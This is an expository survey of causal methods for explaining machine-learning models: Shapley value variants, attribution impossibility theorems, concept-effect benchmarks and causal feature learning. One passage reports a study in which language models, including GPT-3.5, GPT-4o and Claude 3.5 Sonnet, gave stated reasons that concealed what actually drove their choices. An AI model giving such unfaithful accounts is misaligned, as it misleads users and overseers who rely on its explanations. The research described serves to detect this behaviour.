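The network and the data are the same in all three columns. Marginal values describe how the output responds when someone overwrites an input. Conditional values describe what learning an input's value reveals about the output. Causal values describe how the output would respond if someone changed the feature in the world, including through its effects on other inputs, so they describe both the network and the world.

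Heskes and colleagues also split each causal score into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the expected output when input i is set to its actual value and the distribution of the absent inputs stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change when those inputs respond to the intervention. If x₂ causes x₁, the 0.25 for x₂ is entirely indirect and the 0.25 for x₁ is entirely direct. Marginal values, like average causal effects, contain only direct effects.

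Heskes and colleagues' main example is a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values give nearly the same explanation for both days, based almost entirely on temperature. Causal Shapley values also attribute part of each prediction to the season, since 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Heskes and colleagues find this explanation more natural, and it probably is, but they had not tested whether it helps users.

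Wang and colleagues criticise how causal values divide credit between a cause and its effect. When x₂ causes x₁, the score of x₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 only because its cause is also listed as an input. Their method, Shapley Flow, scores the arrows of the causal graph instead. The arrow from x₂ to x₁ gets 0.5, and so does the arrow from x₁ to the output. Both scores measure the same credit at different points on one path, so scores have to add up to 0.5 only across any one cut through the graph.

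The choice of cut also explains part of the dispute. Wang and colleagues treat everything downstream of the cut as the "model" to explain. A cut just before the network gives the marginal scores, and a cut just after the root causes gives the asymmetric ones. For linear models, Shapley Flow recovered both direct and indirect effects without error, while the other methods' average errors on indirect effects ranged from 0.6 to 1.5. The correct answers came from the same graph that the method received, so this test checks the arithmetic. For the health data, Wang and colleagues drew the graph themselves and call it an oversimplification.

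### Where the causal graph comes from

The three columns of the table have identical data, so passive observation cannot show which column applies, and someone has to supply that information. In the software package *shapr* (2025), the user specifies a partial causal order of the inputs and, for causal values, which groups of inputs share a hidden common cause. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the graph from the data with the PC algorithm, a standard method that infers arrows from which variables are independent of each other. With two inputs that always agree, it could not determine which graph is correct.

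*Causal SHAP* also reduces each score according to the feature's estimated causal effect on the real outcome. That seems a mistake if the aim is to explain the network, because it would hide, for example, the image model's reliance on fishermen's fingers.

Other recent work makes it practical to compute do-Shapley values, which use the expected value of a target under do() for every set of features. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) estimates one causal model and uses it to answer all of these queries, instead of deriving a separate formula for each. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) avoids redundant queries. For example, if x₂ affects the output only through x₁, then setting both has the same effect as setting x₁ alone. With d features, the number of distinct cases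 ranges from about d to 2ᵈ, depending on the graph, and for real graphs it is usually well below the maximum. Witter and colleagues also prove that if the data and the graph determine the effect of setting each feature alone, they determine the effects of all combinations. This cuts the number of checks from 2ᵈ to d, but the graph still has to be right.

It's easy to lose track of what the target is. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a blood test for diabetes on patients who have eaten breakfast:

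glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. If the target is diabetes, the do-Shapley values of glucose and breakfast are both zero, because neither causes diabetes in this example. Conditional Shapley values give a large breakfast a negative score, as if it protected against diabetes. This happens because of collider bias, in which two independent causes become correlated once we know their common effect. When a patient's glucose is high, a large breakfast explains the reading and so makes diabetes less likely.

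Martin and Haufe propose observing the feature in question but setting the others by intervention, which brings the score for breakfast to zero. They call the negative score spurious, and also criticise causal Shapley values for producing it. The score is spurious as a statement about diabetes, but it correctly describes how a good network would use breakfast. By their formula, a patient with a glucose reading of 120 has roughly a 75% chance of diabetes after a carbohydrate intake of 20, and almost none after an intake of 80, so a good network would predict a lower risk for the larger breakfast with the same glucose reading. Martin and Haufe's own scores compare expected values of the real outcome, so they would be the same for a network that ignored breakfast.

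Because there are several versions of Shapley values, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper that uses them name the version it computes. A reader who doesn't know the version can't tell whether a score of zero means that the network ignores the input.

### Impossibility theorems

Even after choosing a version of the Shapley value, people often want to infer something that the score does not measure. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues examined whether an input's score shows how the network would respond to a modest change in that input in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). For example, someone might want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether the watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis at all.

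Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average output over a baseline, which can be a single input or a whole dataset. It is linear if, when the network's function is a sum of functions of one input each, each input's score depends only on its own function. Marginal Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions.

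A network with one input can show the problem. If the current input is 0 and the baseline is 1, completeness requires the score to be f(0) − f(1), whatever the network does in between. Two networks that both output 0 at 0 and −1 at 1 therefore both get a score of 1, even if one's output falls steadily between those inputs and the other's rises before it drops. A small increase from the current input would lower the first network's output and raise the second's.

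Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a network can combine any local behaviour with any attribution score, provided that the class of networks includes enough piecewise linear functions and the baseline extends beyond the local neighbourhood. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the score whether the output rises or falls. The rule's worst-case success rate on networks whose output rises, plus its worst-case success rate on networks whose output falls, can't exceed 1, which is the total a coin flip achieves.

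Experiments suggest that marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients do little better on trained networks than in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. The two methods were close to random guessing in almost every test, both at predicting whether the output would rise and at identifying the features to which it was sensitive. Simple gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was near chance.

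Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. A value near zero doesn't show this, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

The theorem does not show that the scores are wrong as measures of what they define, which is an input's share of the difference from the baseline. It also does not cover every version of Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues leave the conditional version to future work, and the copied input shows why their proof does not carry over to it. The network's function is x₁ plus zero, so a linear method has to give x₂ a score of zero, but the conditional version gives it 0.25. Causal values break the same rule when x₂ causes x₁. When the inputs are independent, however, the conditional and causal versions give the same scores as the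 marginal one, so the theorem applies to all three.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering a question about a specific change by making the change and running the network. If the change is small enough, the gradient is sufficient. For a larger change, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect whether a network is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and over 90% of real cases found, as long as the output can't change faster than the pixels do. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels that vary together, so this approach could not cover a whole photograph.

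## Measuring the effect of a human concept

Researchers can easily change one entry on a loan form and rerun the network, but testing whether the quality of the food causes a classifier to rate a restaurant review highly is harder, because no single word conveys food quality. One reviewer praises the lobster, another mentions going back for seconds, and deleting the word "excellent" might remove praise for the decor instead. Similarly, no single pixel shows a person's gender. To measure the effect of such a concept, researchers need pairs of inputs that differ only in that concept.

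### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, treat concepts as causes of an image. The objects in a scene, the lighting and the camera angle determine the pixels, and the pixels determine the classifier's output. For a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[f(image) given do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) given do(C = 0)]

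where f is the classifier's output, such as the probability of one class. In practice, one makes a copy of each image that differs only in C, runs the classifier on both and averages the differences. This is the average causal effect with a concept in place of an input, and here too opposite effects can cancel. Someone also has to name the concept in advance, whereas causal feature learning finds its groups from data. The new difficulty is that the classifier's weights do not show how to carry out do(C = 1). That takes a second process, one that turns concepts into images.

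Goyal and colleagues began with images they could redraw exactly. Each image contains one bar, which the classifier labels as horizontal or vertical, and the concept is the bar's colour. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red. The classifier ignored colour, so recolouring the bars had an effect of 0.00. A non-causal score, the average output on red images minus the average on green ones, was 0.21 because colour and orientation were correlated in the data. If the two classes are equally common, 60% of red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of green bars, so a classifier that uses only orientation will answer "horizontal" 20 percentage points more often for red bars.

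A better-known concept score, TCAV, gave 0.76. TCAV finds the direction in a layer's activations that best separates images with the concept from images without it. It reports the share of images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score. The step is an intervention, although Goyal and colleagues describe TCAV as relying purely on correlations. Correlations in the data affect the choice of direction. Since most red bars are horizontal, the direction from green to red probably also points partly from vertical to horizontal. TCAV also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a tiny increase in the class score on every image would give a TCAV score of 1.

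If a concept correlates strongly enough with the class, the classifier can learn to use it. When 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical ones were red, recolouring the bars shifted the classifier's output by 0.58. Only recolouring the bars, or an equivalent intervention, can show whether the classifier uses colour or its output merely correlates with it.

For photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers, and its decoder builds an image from such a list plus labels for the class and the concept. They produced pairs of images by keeping the list and the class label the same and flipping the concept label. To check the method, they pasted an object onto 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers in a set of photographs, which let them measure the object's true effect, 0.69. Pairs in which both images came from the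 decoder gave an estimate of 0.65, and the non-causal average gave 0.84. Comparing each real photograph with a generated counterpart gave 0.35, perhaps because the comparison also includes anything the decoder fails to reproduce.

### Training a network to forget a concept

In 2020, programs that could rewrite a text and change only one concept were not good enough to use in this way. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, therefore changed the network's representation of the text and left the text alone. They started from BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors for a classifier to use, and trained a second copy further on the loss

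L = L(language) + L(control) − λ L(concept)

L(language) is the loss on BERT's usual tasks, such as predicting hidden words. L(concept) is the loss of a small classifier that predicts the concept from the vectors. Because of the minus sign, training changes BERT's weights to increase this loss, while the classifier's own weights change to reduce it. The factor λ sets how much this term counts. L(control) is the loss on a related concept that the vectors should keep, such as race when the aim is to remove gender. Feder and colleagues then trained a classifier for the actual task on each copy of BERT. For each text, they added up the absolute differences between the two classifiers' class probabilities. The estimated effect is the average of these sums.

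The procedure approximates comparing each text with a version that never expressed the concept but was otherwise the same. It shows how much the predictions of this kind of classifier change when information about the concept is missing, but it does not intervene on the original network, because the second copy has different weights and its own classifier. The absolute values hide the direction of the effect, and chance differences between the two classifiers can inflate its estimated size.

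CausaLM's estimates were close to the measured effects. In product and film reviews, deleting every adjective ("It's a lovely table" becomes "It's a table") had an effect of 0.397, and CausaLM estimated 0.385. For race and gender, Feder and colleagues used 33,738 template sentences about people's moods and swapped the names and pronouns. When race had almost no correlation with mood in the data, the measured effect of race was 0.014 and the estimate was 0.046. When they made the two correlate, the measured effect was 0.345 and the estimate was 0.332. INLP, a method that removes a concept from the vectors without protecting related ones, estimated 0.591 and 0.650 in these two cases.

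The agreement on race and gender is less convincing than it looks, because the edit swaps the concept while the estimate removes it. Suppose a classifier gives "joy" a probability of 60% when the sentence is about a man and 40% when it is about a woman. Swapping the gender changes the probability by 20 points, but a classifier that doesn't use gender and gives 50% differs from the original by only 10 points. The two measures should therefore differ even if both are perfect. The comparison for adjectives is fair because both the edit and the estimate remove them.

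### Restaurant reviews with a measured effect

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid workers to write counterfactual versions of 2,299 OpenTable reviews. The workers were to make one aspect (food, service, ambience or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned, and leave the rest alone. In the paper's illustration, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", and the rating drops from four stars to two. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the aspects in each text, and five gave it a star rating.

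The measured effect for one review is the classifier's output on the edited text minus its output on the original. Changing the food from bad to good raised the rating predicted by a BERT classifier by 1.90 stars on average, and the human ratings by 1.84. The same change to service raised them by 1.42 and 0.98 stars, so the effect on the classifier was about 45% larger than the effect on human ratings. A correct explanation of the classifier must give the effect of service as 1.42 stars, because it describes the classifier's predictions rather than the human ratings.

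Abraham and colleagues then tested how well explanation methods could predict the change in the classifier's five output probabilities for each review. The table shows their errors in the direction of the change, in its size and in both together, so lower is better:

| Method | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar real review | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
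| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Non-causal average | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The method in the first row is a deliberately simple baseline. It finds another real review with the aspects that the edited review should have, and uses the classifier's output on that review. S-Learner is almost as simple. It fits a logistic regression to predict the classifier's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label. ConceptSHAP, which applies Shapley values to concepts, did worse than guessing on two of the three measures.

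Abraham and colleagues correctly conclude that most methods cannot beat a simple baseline, but the comparison was uneven. The first two methods were given the direction of the change and predicted labels for all the aspects, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM were not even given whether the food was to become better or worse. Unsurprisingly, TCAV did no better than chance on direction. CausaLM can also estimate only the effect of removing a concept, and about two-fifths of the benchmark's pairs reverse one. INLP lacked the same information but still had the best direction score for BERT, although it did no better than chance for GPT-2, another language model.

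None of these methods used the edited reviews in training. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) proposes using them to train a second model to reproduce the classifier's behaviour on both original and counterfactual texts.

### Language models as editors

Language models have since become good enough to do the rewriting. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) used a language model to change a single concept in a text while keeping the confounding concepts fixed. On CEBaB, this worked better than looking for similar texts.

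In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) doubt that this success means much. They argue that people and language models both make the smallest edit that fits the instruction, so CEBaB rewards imitation of human editors. Their benchmark starts from invented equations that link the concepts. GPT-4o writes a text from a set of concept values, a template and a fictional persona. To produce the counterfactual, they change one concept, recalculate every concept that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and persona. The three datasets, of medical forum posts, job applicants' statements and interviews with nurses, contain about 3,200 pairs of texts, each text a little over 300 words long.

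The ranking reversed on this benchmark. The best method fine-tunes a small language model on the task and uses its vectors to find the three most similar texts that have the new concept value. Its average error was 0.34, and it ranked two concept changes in the right order 74% of the time. A version of CEBaB's simple baseline had an average error of 0.45 and got the order right 69% of the time. Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average error of 0.55 and got the order right 49% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

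The quality of the rewriting probably explains less of the reversal than Toker and colleagues suggest. Gemini had no access to the invented equations, while the matching methods chose from texts that those equations and GPT-4o had produced. The benchmark also measures something different from CEBaB. In one of its examples, changing a nurse's gender to female also moves her from the psychiatric department to intensive care. The effect therefore includes gender's influence through other concepts, whereas CEBaB's editors were told to keep other concepts unchanged. An auditor testing whether a model reacts to gender itself would want the department to stay the same.

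Toker and colleagues also report that proprietary language models react much less to demographic concepts, and suggest that developers trained them to do so. They tested only one proprietary model, GPT-4o. It reacted less than the fine-tuned models to race, gender and age in job applications, but in the nurse interviews it reacted to race more than any of the other four models. The fine-tuned models, unlike GPT-4o, had learned from data in which demographics affect the answer, so GPT-4o would be expected to react less even if its developers had not trained it to.

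Concept effects can also show whether a chatbot's stated reasons are accurate. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the man 26% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

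The full method uses a language model to list the concepts in each question and edit them one at a time. Matton and colleagues then check whether the concepts with large effects are the ones the explanations mention. On questions about social bias, they found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all gave some explanations that hid the influence of safety measures. These models and those in LIBERTy date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models.

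### Whether an edit changes only one thing

All of these measurements depend on the edits changing only the concept. If an edit changes something else too, the difference in output is still a causal effect, but of the whole edit. A random sample of CEBaB's pairs includes "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!". The benchmark treats this pair as a change in ambience from negative to unmentioned, which matches the majority of the workers' labels. But the rating goes from one star to five, plainly because the reviewer's whole opinion has changed.

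Abraham and colleagues mainly checked the edited texts by having other workers label them, and 99% of the edits got the intended label for the aspect. As the Shorebreak pair shows, these labels can miss changes outside the four aspects. A second check used 176 pairs of edits, each pair made separately from the same review with the same goal. Most pairs differed by at most one star in their majority rating, which Abraham and colleagues consider minor. But changing bad service to good raises the rating by only 0.98 stars, so a one-star difference would be about as large as the effect being measured. This noise matters less for averages than for the scores on individual reviews. Abraham and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could identify who wrote an edit. Choosing among the ten busiest workers, it was right 14% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

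In LIBERTy, 13 people checked whether the texts expressed the intended concept values. They found 94% of the values on average, but only 85% in the job applications, perhaps because GPT-4o tends to leave out socially sensitive details. Changing a value that the text omits cannot affect the classifier, so some of the effects measured in the job applications may be too small.

Goyal and colleagues proposed two tests for effects estimated with generated images. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and for handwritten digits the effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. Changing a meaningless mark, added at random to half of the images, should have no effect, and the result was 0.003. They note that passing does not prove an estimate correct. The second test cannot detect the main danger, which is that the generator might add a car whenever it adds a bicycle because the two usually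 appear together, since the random mark does not correlate with anything.

More recent editing tools still change more than the intended concept. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that text instructions to an image generator often alter the background or unrelated attributes, and *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) cites evidence that counterfactual versions of a text can accidentally change a person's profession. *Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* (2025) uses a vision-language model to describe the frames before and after the edit, leaving out the attributes in the causal graph, and measures how similar the descriptions are. This can catch a changed background, but a classifier may react to differences the descriptions omit.

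Even with a perfect editor, the measured effect of a concept can depend on how the edit is worded. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that one can change a patient's gender in a prompt by stating it outright or by replacing the pronouns, and a language model may respond differently to the two, so "the effect of gender" has no single value until someone specifies the edit. The paper proposes measuring how much harmless rewording changes the output, and crediting the concept only with an effect beyond that. In the nursing example, this would mean rephrasing the candidates' descriptions without changing their genders, and checking that the model's preference moves by much less than 44 points.

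## Learning which features of an image cause a response

A researcher can measure the effect of a feature such as food quality or gender only after thinking of it, and the feature that matters may not have a name. Causal feature learning instead constructs the high-level cause from raw pixels. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt developed it in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) for responses to images, such as a person's judgement or the firing of a neuron. The method groups images that have the same effect on the response and treats the group as the value of a new variable, called a macro-variable because each of its values covers many detailed states. Temperature is another macro-variable, since many arrangements of molecules share one temperature. Pixels make up the variable's value rather than cause it, so nobody can change the value without changing pixels.

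### Sorting images by prediction and by effect

Suppose a doctor looks at a chest X-ray and decides whether to order a treatment (T = 1 if so). C is 1 if the X-ray shows a shadow. H is 1 for the half of the patients who arrive as emergencies. The emergency department's machine prints a small mark, S, on every image it takes, so S always equals H. The doctor ignores the mark but knows which patients are emergencies, and orders the treatment with probability

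P(T = 1) = 0.2 + 0.5C + 0.2H

A researcher has the X-rays and the decisions but no record of which patients were emergencies. Emergency status, H, is then a hidden confounder, because it affects both the image and the decision.

The observational partition groups images that have the same P(T given image). Since the mark gives H away, there are four groups:

| | No mark | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| No shadow | 0.2 | 0.4 |
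| Shadow | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The causal partition groups images that have the same P(T given do(image)). Here do(image) means handing the doctor a chosen X-ray, marked or not, without changing the patient or anything else the doctor knows. The mark now reveals nothing about H, which is 1 half the time, so

P(T = 1 given do(image)) = 0.2 + 0.5C + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 + 0.5C

This gives only two groups, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8. The visual cause is the variable whose value is an image's causal group. In this example, it is whether the image contains a shadow, although nobody specified shadows in advance. Chalupka and colleagues call whatever separates the observational groups within a causal group the "spurious correlate", which here is the mark. They prove that the visual cause and the spurious correlate together contain all the information about T that is in the image.

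Chalupka and colleagues also point out that the visual cause can carry information that isn't causal. Observed data can then give the wrong size for the effect even when they give the right groups. Suppose the machine prints no marks and half of the patients have a shadow, but 90% of those with a shadow are emergencies, compared with 10% of those without. The doctor then orders the treatment for 88% of patients with a shadow and 22% of the others. Swapping X-rays at random would change these rates to 80% and 30%. Both partitions consist of the same two groups, but the observed gap is 66 points and the effect is only 50.

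### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In the first version of the example, the observational groups 0.2 and 0.4 merge into one causal group, and 0.7 and 0.9 merge into the other. The causal partition is then a coarsening of the observational one, meaning that each causal group consists of whole observational groups. According to the Causal Coarsening Theorem, this is almost always true.

The word "almost" allows for rare exceptions. Suppose the shadow and the emergency each add 0.3, so that P(T = 1) = 0.2 + 0.3C + 0.3H. Marked images without a shadow and unmarked images with one then both have an observed probability of 0.5, so they share an observational group. But under intervention, the probability is 0.35 for the first kind and 0.65 for the second. The theorem's conclusion fails here only because the two added amounts are exactly equal. If they were drawn at random from a continuous range,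 the chance of a tie would be zero. Such exceptions have measure zero, like a line drawn on a plane, which has no area.

*Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (Chalupka, 2017) gives the correct statement. A confounding partition groups images that have the same P(image given H). Among all probability distributions over T, H and the image that share a given causal partition and a given confounding partition, those whose causal partition is not a coarsening of the observational partition have measure zero.

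The original version held the observational partition fixed instead, and Jiji Zhang pointed out an error in it. Once we require two images to have the same P(T given image), we can't dismiss that equality as an unlikely coincidence. Two images with different effects can satisfy it if confounding offsets the difference, and almost all the distributions that satisfy it do so in this way.

The corrected theorem therefore needs the assumption, which Chalupka states openly, that images share an observational group because nature contains macro-variables, not because unrelated probabilities happen to balance. This is reasonable in many sciences, but the mathematics doesn't support it, since exact macro-variables also require exact equalities and so also have measure zero among all possible distributions. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, add that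 measure-zero results matter only if one accepts ordinary mathematical volume as the right way to weight possible distributions.

Near-coincidences are a more practical worry. If the shadow added 0.30 and the emergency 0.31, the theorem's conclusion would hold, but the researcher would have to distinguish observed probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51. That takes roughly 20,000 decisions in each group. With less data, the researcher would group together images with quite different effects.

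The theorem greatly reduces the number of experiments needed. A black-and-white picture of only ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, which is too many to test. If all the images in an observational group have the same effect, one image from each group is enough. The X-ray study would need four experiments, each with enough trials to estimate a probability.

### Learning the cause and changing it

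The learning algorithm begins with images sorted into observational groups. The researcher picks one image from each group, presents it under experimental control and measures how often the response follows. The algorithm assigns that value to every image in the group and merges groups with equal values. In the X-ray example, the four measurements would be 0.3, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8. A neural network then learns to predict these values from the pixels, so that it can also predict them for new images.

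The published algorithm assumes that P(T given image) is known for every training image. In practice, most photographs occur only once, so a researcher has to estimate these probabilities with another predictor, whose errors carry over into the groups.

Once the network has learned the cause, it can help to alter it. A manipulator function takes an image and a desired causal group, and returns the closest image that belongs to that group. "Closest" depends on how one measures distance, and Chalupka and colleagues used the ordinary straight-line distance between lists of pixel values. For a starting image i and a target value k, they search for the image j that minimises

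(1 − α) |C(j) − k| + α d(i, j)

where C(j) is the network's estimate of the causal value, d is the distance and α sets how much closeness counts. They then present the altered image to the real person or system, record the true response, add the result to the training data and retrain the network. The search doesn't check that spurious features stay the same. Chalupka and colleagues rely on the smallness of the change to leave them alone.

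They first tested this on artificial images containing a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, with noise in about 3% of the pixels. The response was also artificial. Inserting a horizontal bar raised its probability from 1/6 to 5/6. A vertical bar had no effect but shared a hidden cause with the response, which occurred in 2/3 of the images with a vertical bar and 1/3 of those without. (The paper calls the two bars equally good predictors, but by its own probabilities the gap for the horizontal bar is twice as large.)

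In the first round, almost 40% of the manipulations failed to change the response. The network had already trained on correct causal labels, but those labels covered only the original images. The search led to images unlike any of them, where the network's estimates were often wrong. By the twentieth round, only 6% of the manipulations failed, and the manipulator had learned to ignore the vertical bars.

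The second experiment used handwritten digits and human judgements. For each of the ten digits, a network learned to tell that digit from the rest, using 2,500 examples of the digit and 2,500 of the others. Each network then altered 1,000 images, either to create its digit or to remove it. Each round used 200 annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Five annotators labelled each of the resulting 10,000 images, and the majority determined the label. Over successive rounds, the alterations failed less often but became larger, since turning a 9 into a convincing 0 means redrawing whole strokes.

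This experiment tested the manipulator but not the coarsening theorem. As Chalupka and colleagues note, standard labelled image collections are already causal data, because people produce the labels in an experiment by looking at the pictures. Nothing outside the picture influences both the picture and the label.

The digit experiment is also closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people barely notice but a network misclassifies them. The manipulator searches for the smallest change that switches the network's answer, which is also how one makes an adversarial example. If the annotators still see a 9, the image goes back into the training set labeled as a 9. Chalupka and colleagues suggest viewing the procedure as an attempt to train a network that resists such examples. The falling failure rate is encouraging, but they did not test the finished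 networks against deliberate attacks.

### Effects that also need constructing

The method described so far requires someone to specify the response, such as "orders the treatment" or "sees a 7". *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) extended it to responses made up of many measurements, such as recordings from many neurons. The extended method still groups causes that have the same effect. It also groups two detailed outcomes if each possible intervention makes one as likely as the other.

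They simulated recordings of 100 neurons during the presentation of images of bars. A horizontal bar made half of the neurons fire in a joint pulse, and a vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a 30 Hz rhythm, each with probability 0.8. The other neurons were unaffected by the images and fired in a separate rhythm half the time. From 10,000 images and the resulting recordings, the algorithm recovered the four causes (either bar, both or neither) and the four effects (pulse, rhythm, both or neither). Clustering the recordings alone would have split each effect in two according to whether the irrelevant rhythm was present. Here again the data came from intervention, so the result did not depend on the theorem.

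A good macro-variable must also have a definite effect. Chalupka illustrates this with total cholesterol, which combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, with HDL, which supposedly prevents it. Two people with the same total can face different risks, and an instruction to lower the total doesn't specify which kind to lower. Causal feature learning would put them in separate groups.

The best-known application is to the weather. El Niño is a warming of the eastern and central tropical Pacific that recurs every three to seven years, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. In *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016) asked whether an algorithm could find both without information about when they had occurred. They used 13,140 maps of east–west wind and 13,140 of sea surface temperature, from 1979 to 2014. Each map was a weekly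 average on a 9-by-55 grid. There was one average per day, so the weeks overlap and there are far fewer independent observations than maps.

Estimating a full probability distribution over temperature maps was infeasible, so a neural network learned to predict the average temperature map from the wind map, and the algorithm grouped winds with similar predictions. It then grouped the temperature maps by how densely similar maps cluster under each type of wind, measuring density by distances to near neighbours. Chalupka and colleagues accepted the risk that two winds could produce the same average temperatures and still differ in other ways.

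Chalupka and colleagues set the number of groups at four for wind and four for temperature. About 75% of the maps in one temperature group met the usual threshold for El Niño, at least 0.5°C above normal in a standard region, and about 85% of those in another met the threshold for La Niña. K-means, a standard clustering method, did not match this precision even with 16 groups. The El Niño group appeared only when winds along the equator were unusually westerly. Those winds came with El Niño a quarter of the time and with milder warmth otherwise. When the researchers shuffled the dates, so that winds no longer matched temperatures, all four wind groups predicted nearly the same temperatures and El Niño disappeared from the results.

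The comparisons are good evidence that El Niño is a natural unit in the relation between wind and sea, but they do not establish that wind causes it. All the data are observational, the sea also affects the wind, and the theorem covers only systems without such feedback. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge this and propose running the missing experiments in climate simulations. However, they write that winds within one group are guaranteed to have the same effect on the sea. This claim would be too strong even without the feedback, because the algorithm compares only averages and sorts all winds into however many groups the user requests.

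### Which differences should count

Kinney and Watson argue that the definitions keep some things apart that belong together and merge others that don't. Their example gives the probability of dying at various ages under three smoking habits:

| | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Smokes another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
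| Doesn't smoke | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

The two kinds of smoker differ only trivially, but the definition requires exact equality, so it separates them. This part of the criticism applies more to the definition than to the practice, since any clustering algorithm would group them together.

The other half seems more serious. In every row, dying before 50 is as likely as living to 90, so the method treats these as one outcome, which no sensible study would do. The grouping also depends on how someone happens to divide the outcomes. Splitting "under 50" into two age bands would make each band less likely than "90 or over", so the method would no longer group them with it, even though nothing about smoking or death had changed.

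Kinney and Watson address this by adding the preferences of whoever will use the result. They group outcomes that the user values equally, and they group causes that are all best for the user or all less than best. With their invented preferences, not smoking is best, so the two kinds of smoking merge. But this rule can merge too much, because it groups any two options that are less than best. For someone who has a better alternative, it would treat a habit that shortens life by a year and a poison that kills at once as the same cause.

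Kinney and Watson also reanalyzed the El Niño data for a user who strongly prefers a sea temperature near 26°C. The result mainly separated strong westerly winds from everything else. They anticipate the complaint that such an algorithm only reflects the user's interests instead of discovering anything, and reply that discovery always serves some goal. They have a point, but Chalupka already accepts that macro-variables depend on the task, since choosing a different response gives different groups. Researchers can choose a response that suits their interests and still let the data determine which causes are equivalent.

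Later work mostly relaxes the demand for exact equality. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, extend the theorem to continuous outcomes by dividing them into bins. They warn that if every detailed state has a different effect, the exact causal partition puts each state in its own group and simplifies nothing. They prove that approximate groupings always exist, but this guarantee covers only averages over sizeable parts of a group, so individual members may still have quite different effects. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) presents a method that compresses a variable while preserving control over its effect, and recovers the original macro-variables when it preserves all of that control. Causal abstraction also relates detailed causal models to high-level ones.

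### When the response is a network's output

Causal feature learning might seem ideal for explaining an image classifier: let T be the classifier's output and learn its visual cause. But the output depends on the image and nothing else, so there is no H, and

P(T given image) = P(T given do(image))

for every image. The two partitions coincide and the theorem saves no work. Confounding in the training data doesn't alter this. It may influence which weights the network learns, but once they are fixed, the output is a function of the pixels.

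The visual cause of the output is then the same as the output, so it explains nothing to say that a network classifies a picture as a fish because the picture belongs to the group it classifies as fish. If T is the network's exact score, almost every image may be in its own group. A manipulator function would still find the smallest change to an image that alters the output. This would be a true causal fact about the network, but the result may be an adversarial example in which nobody can see what changed.

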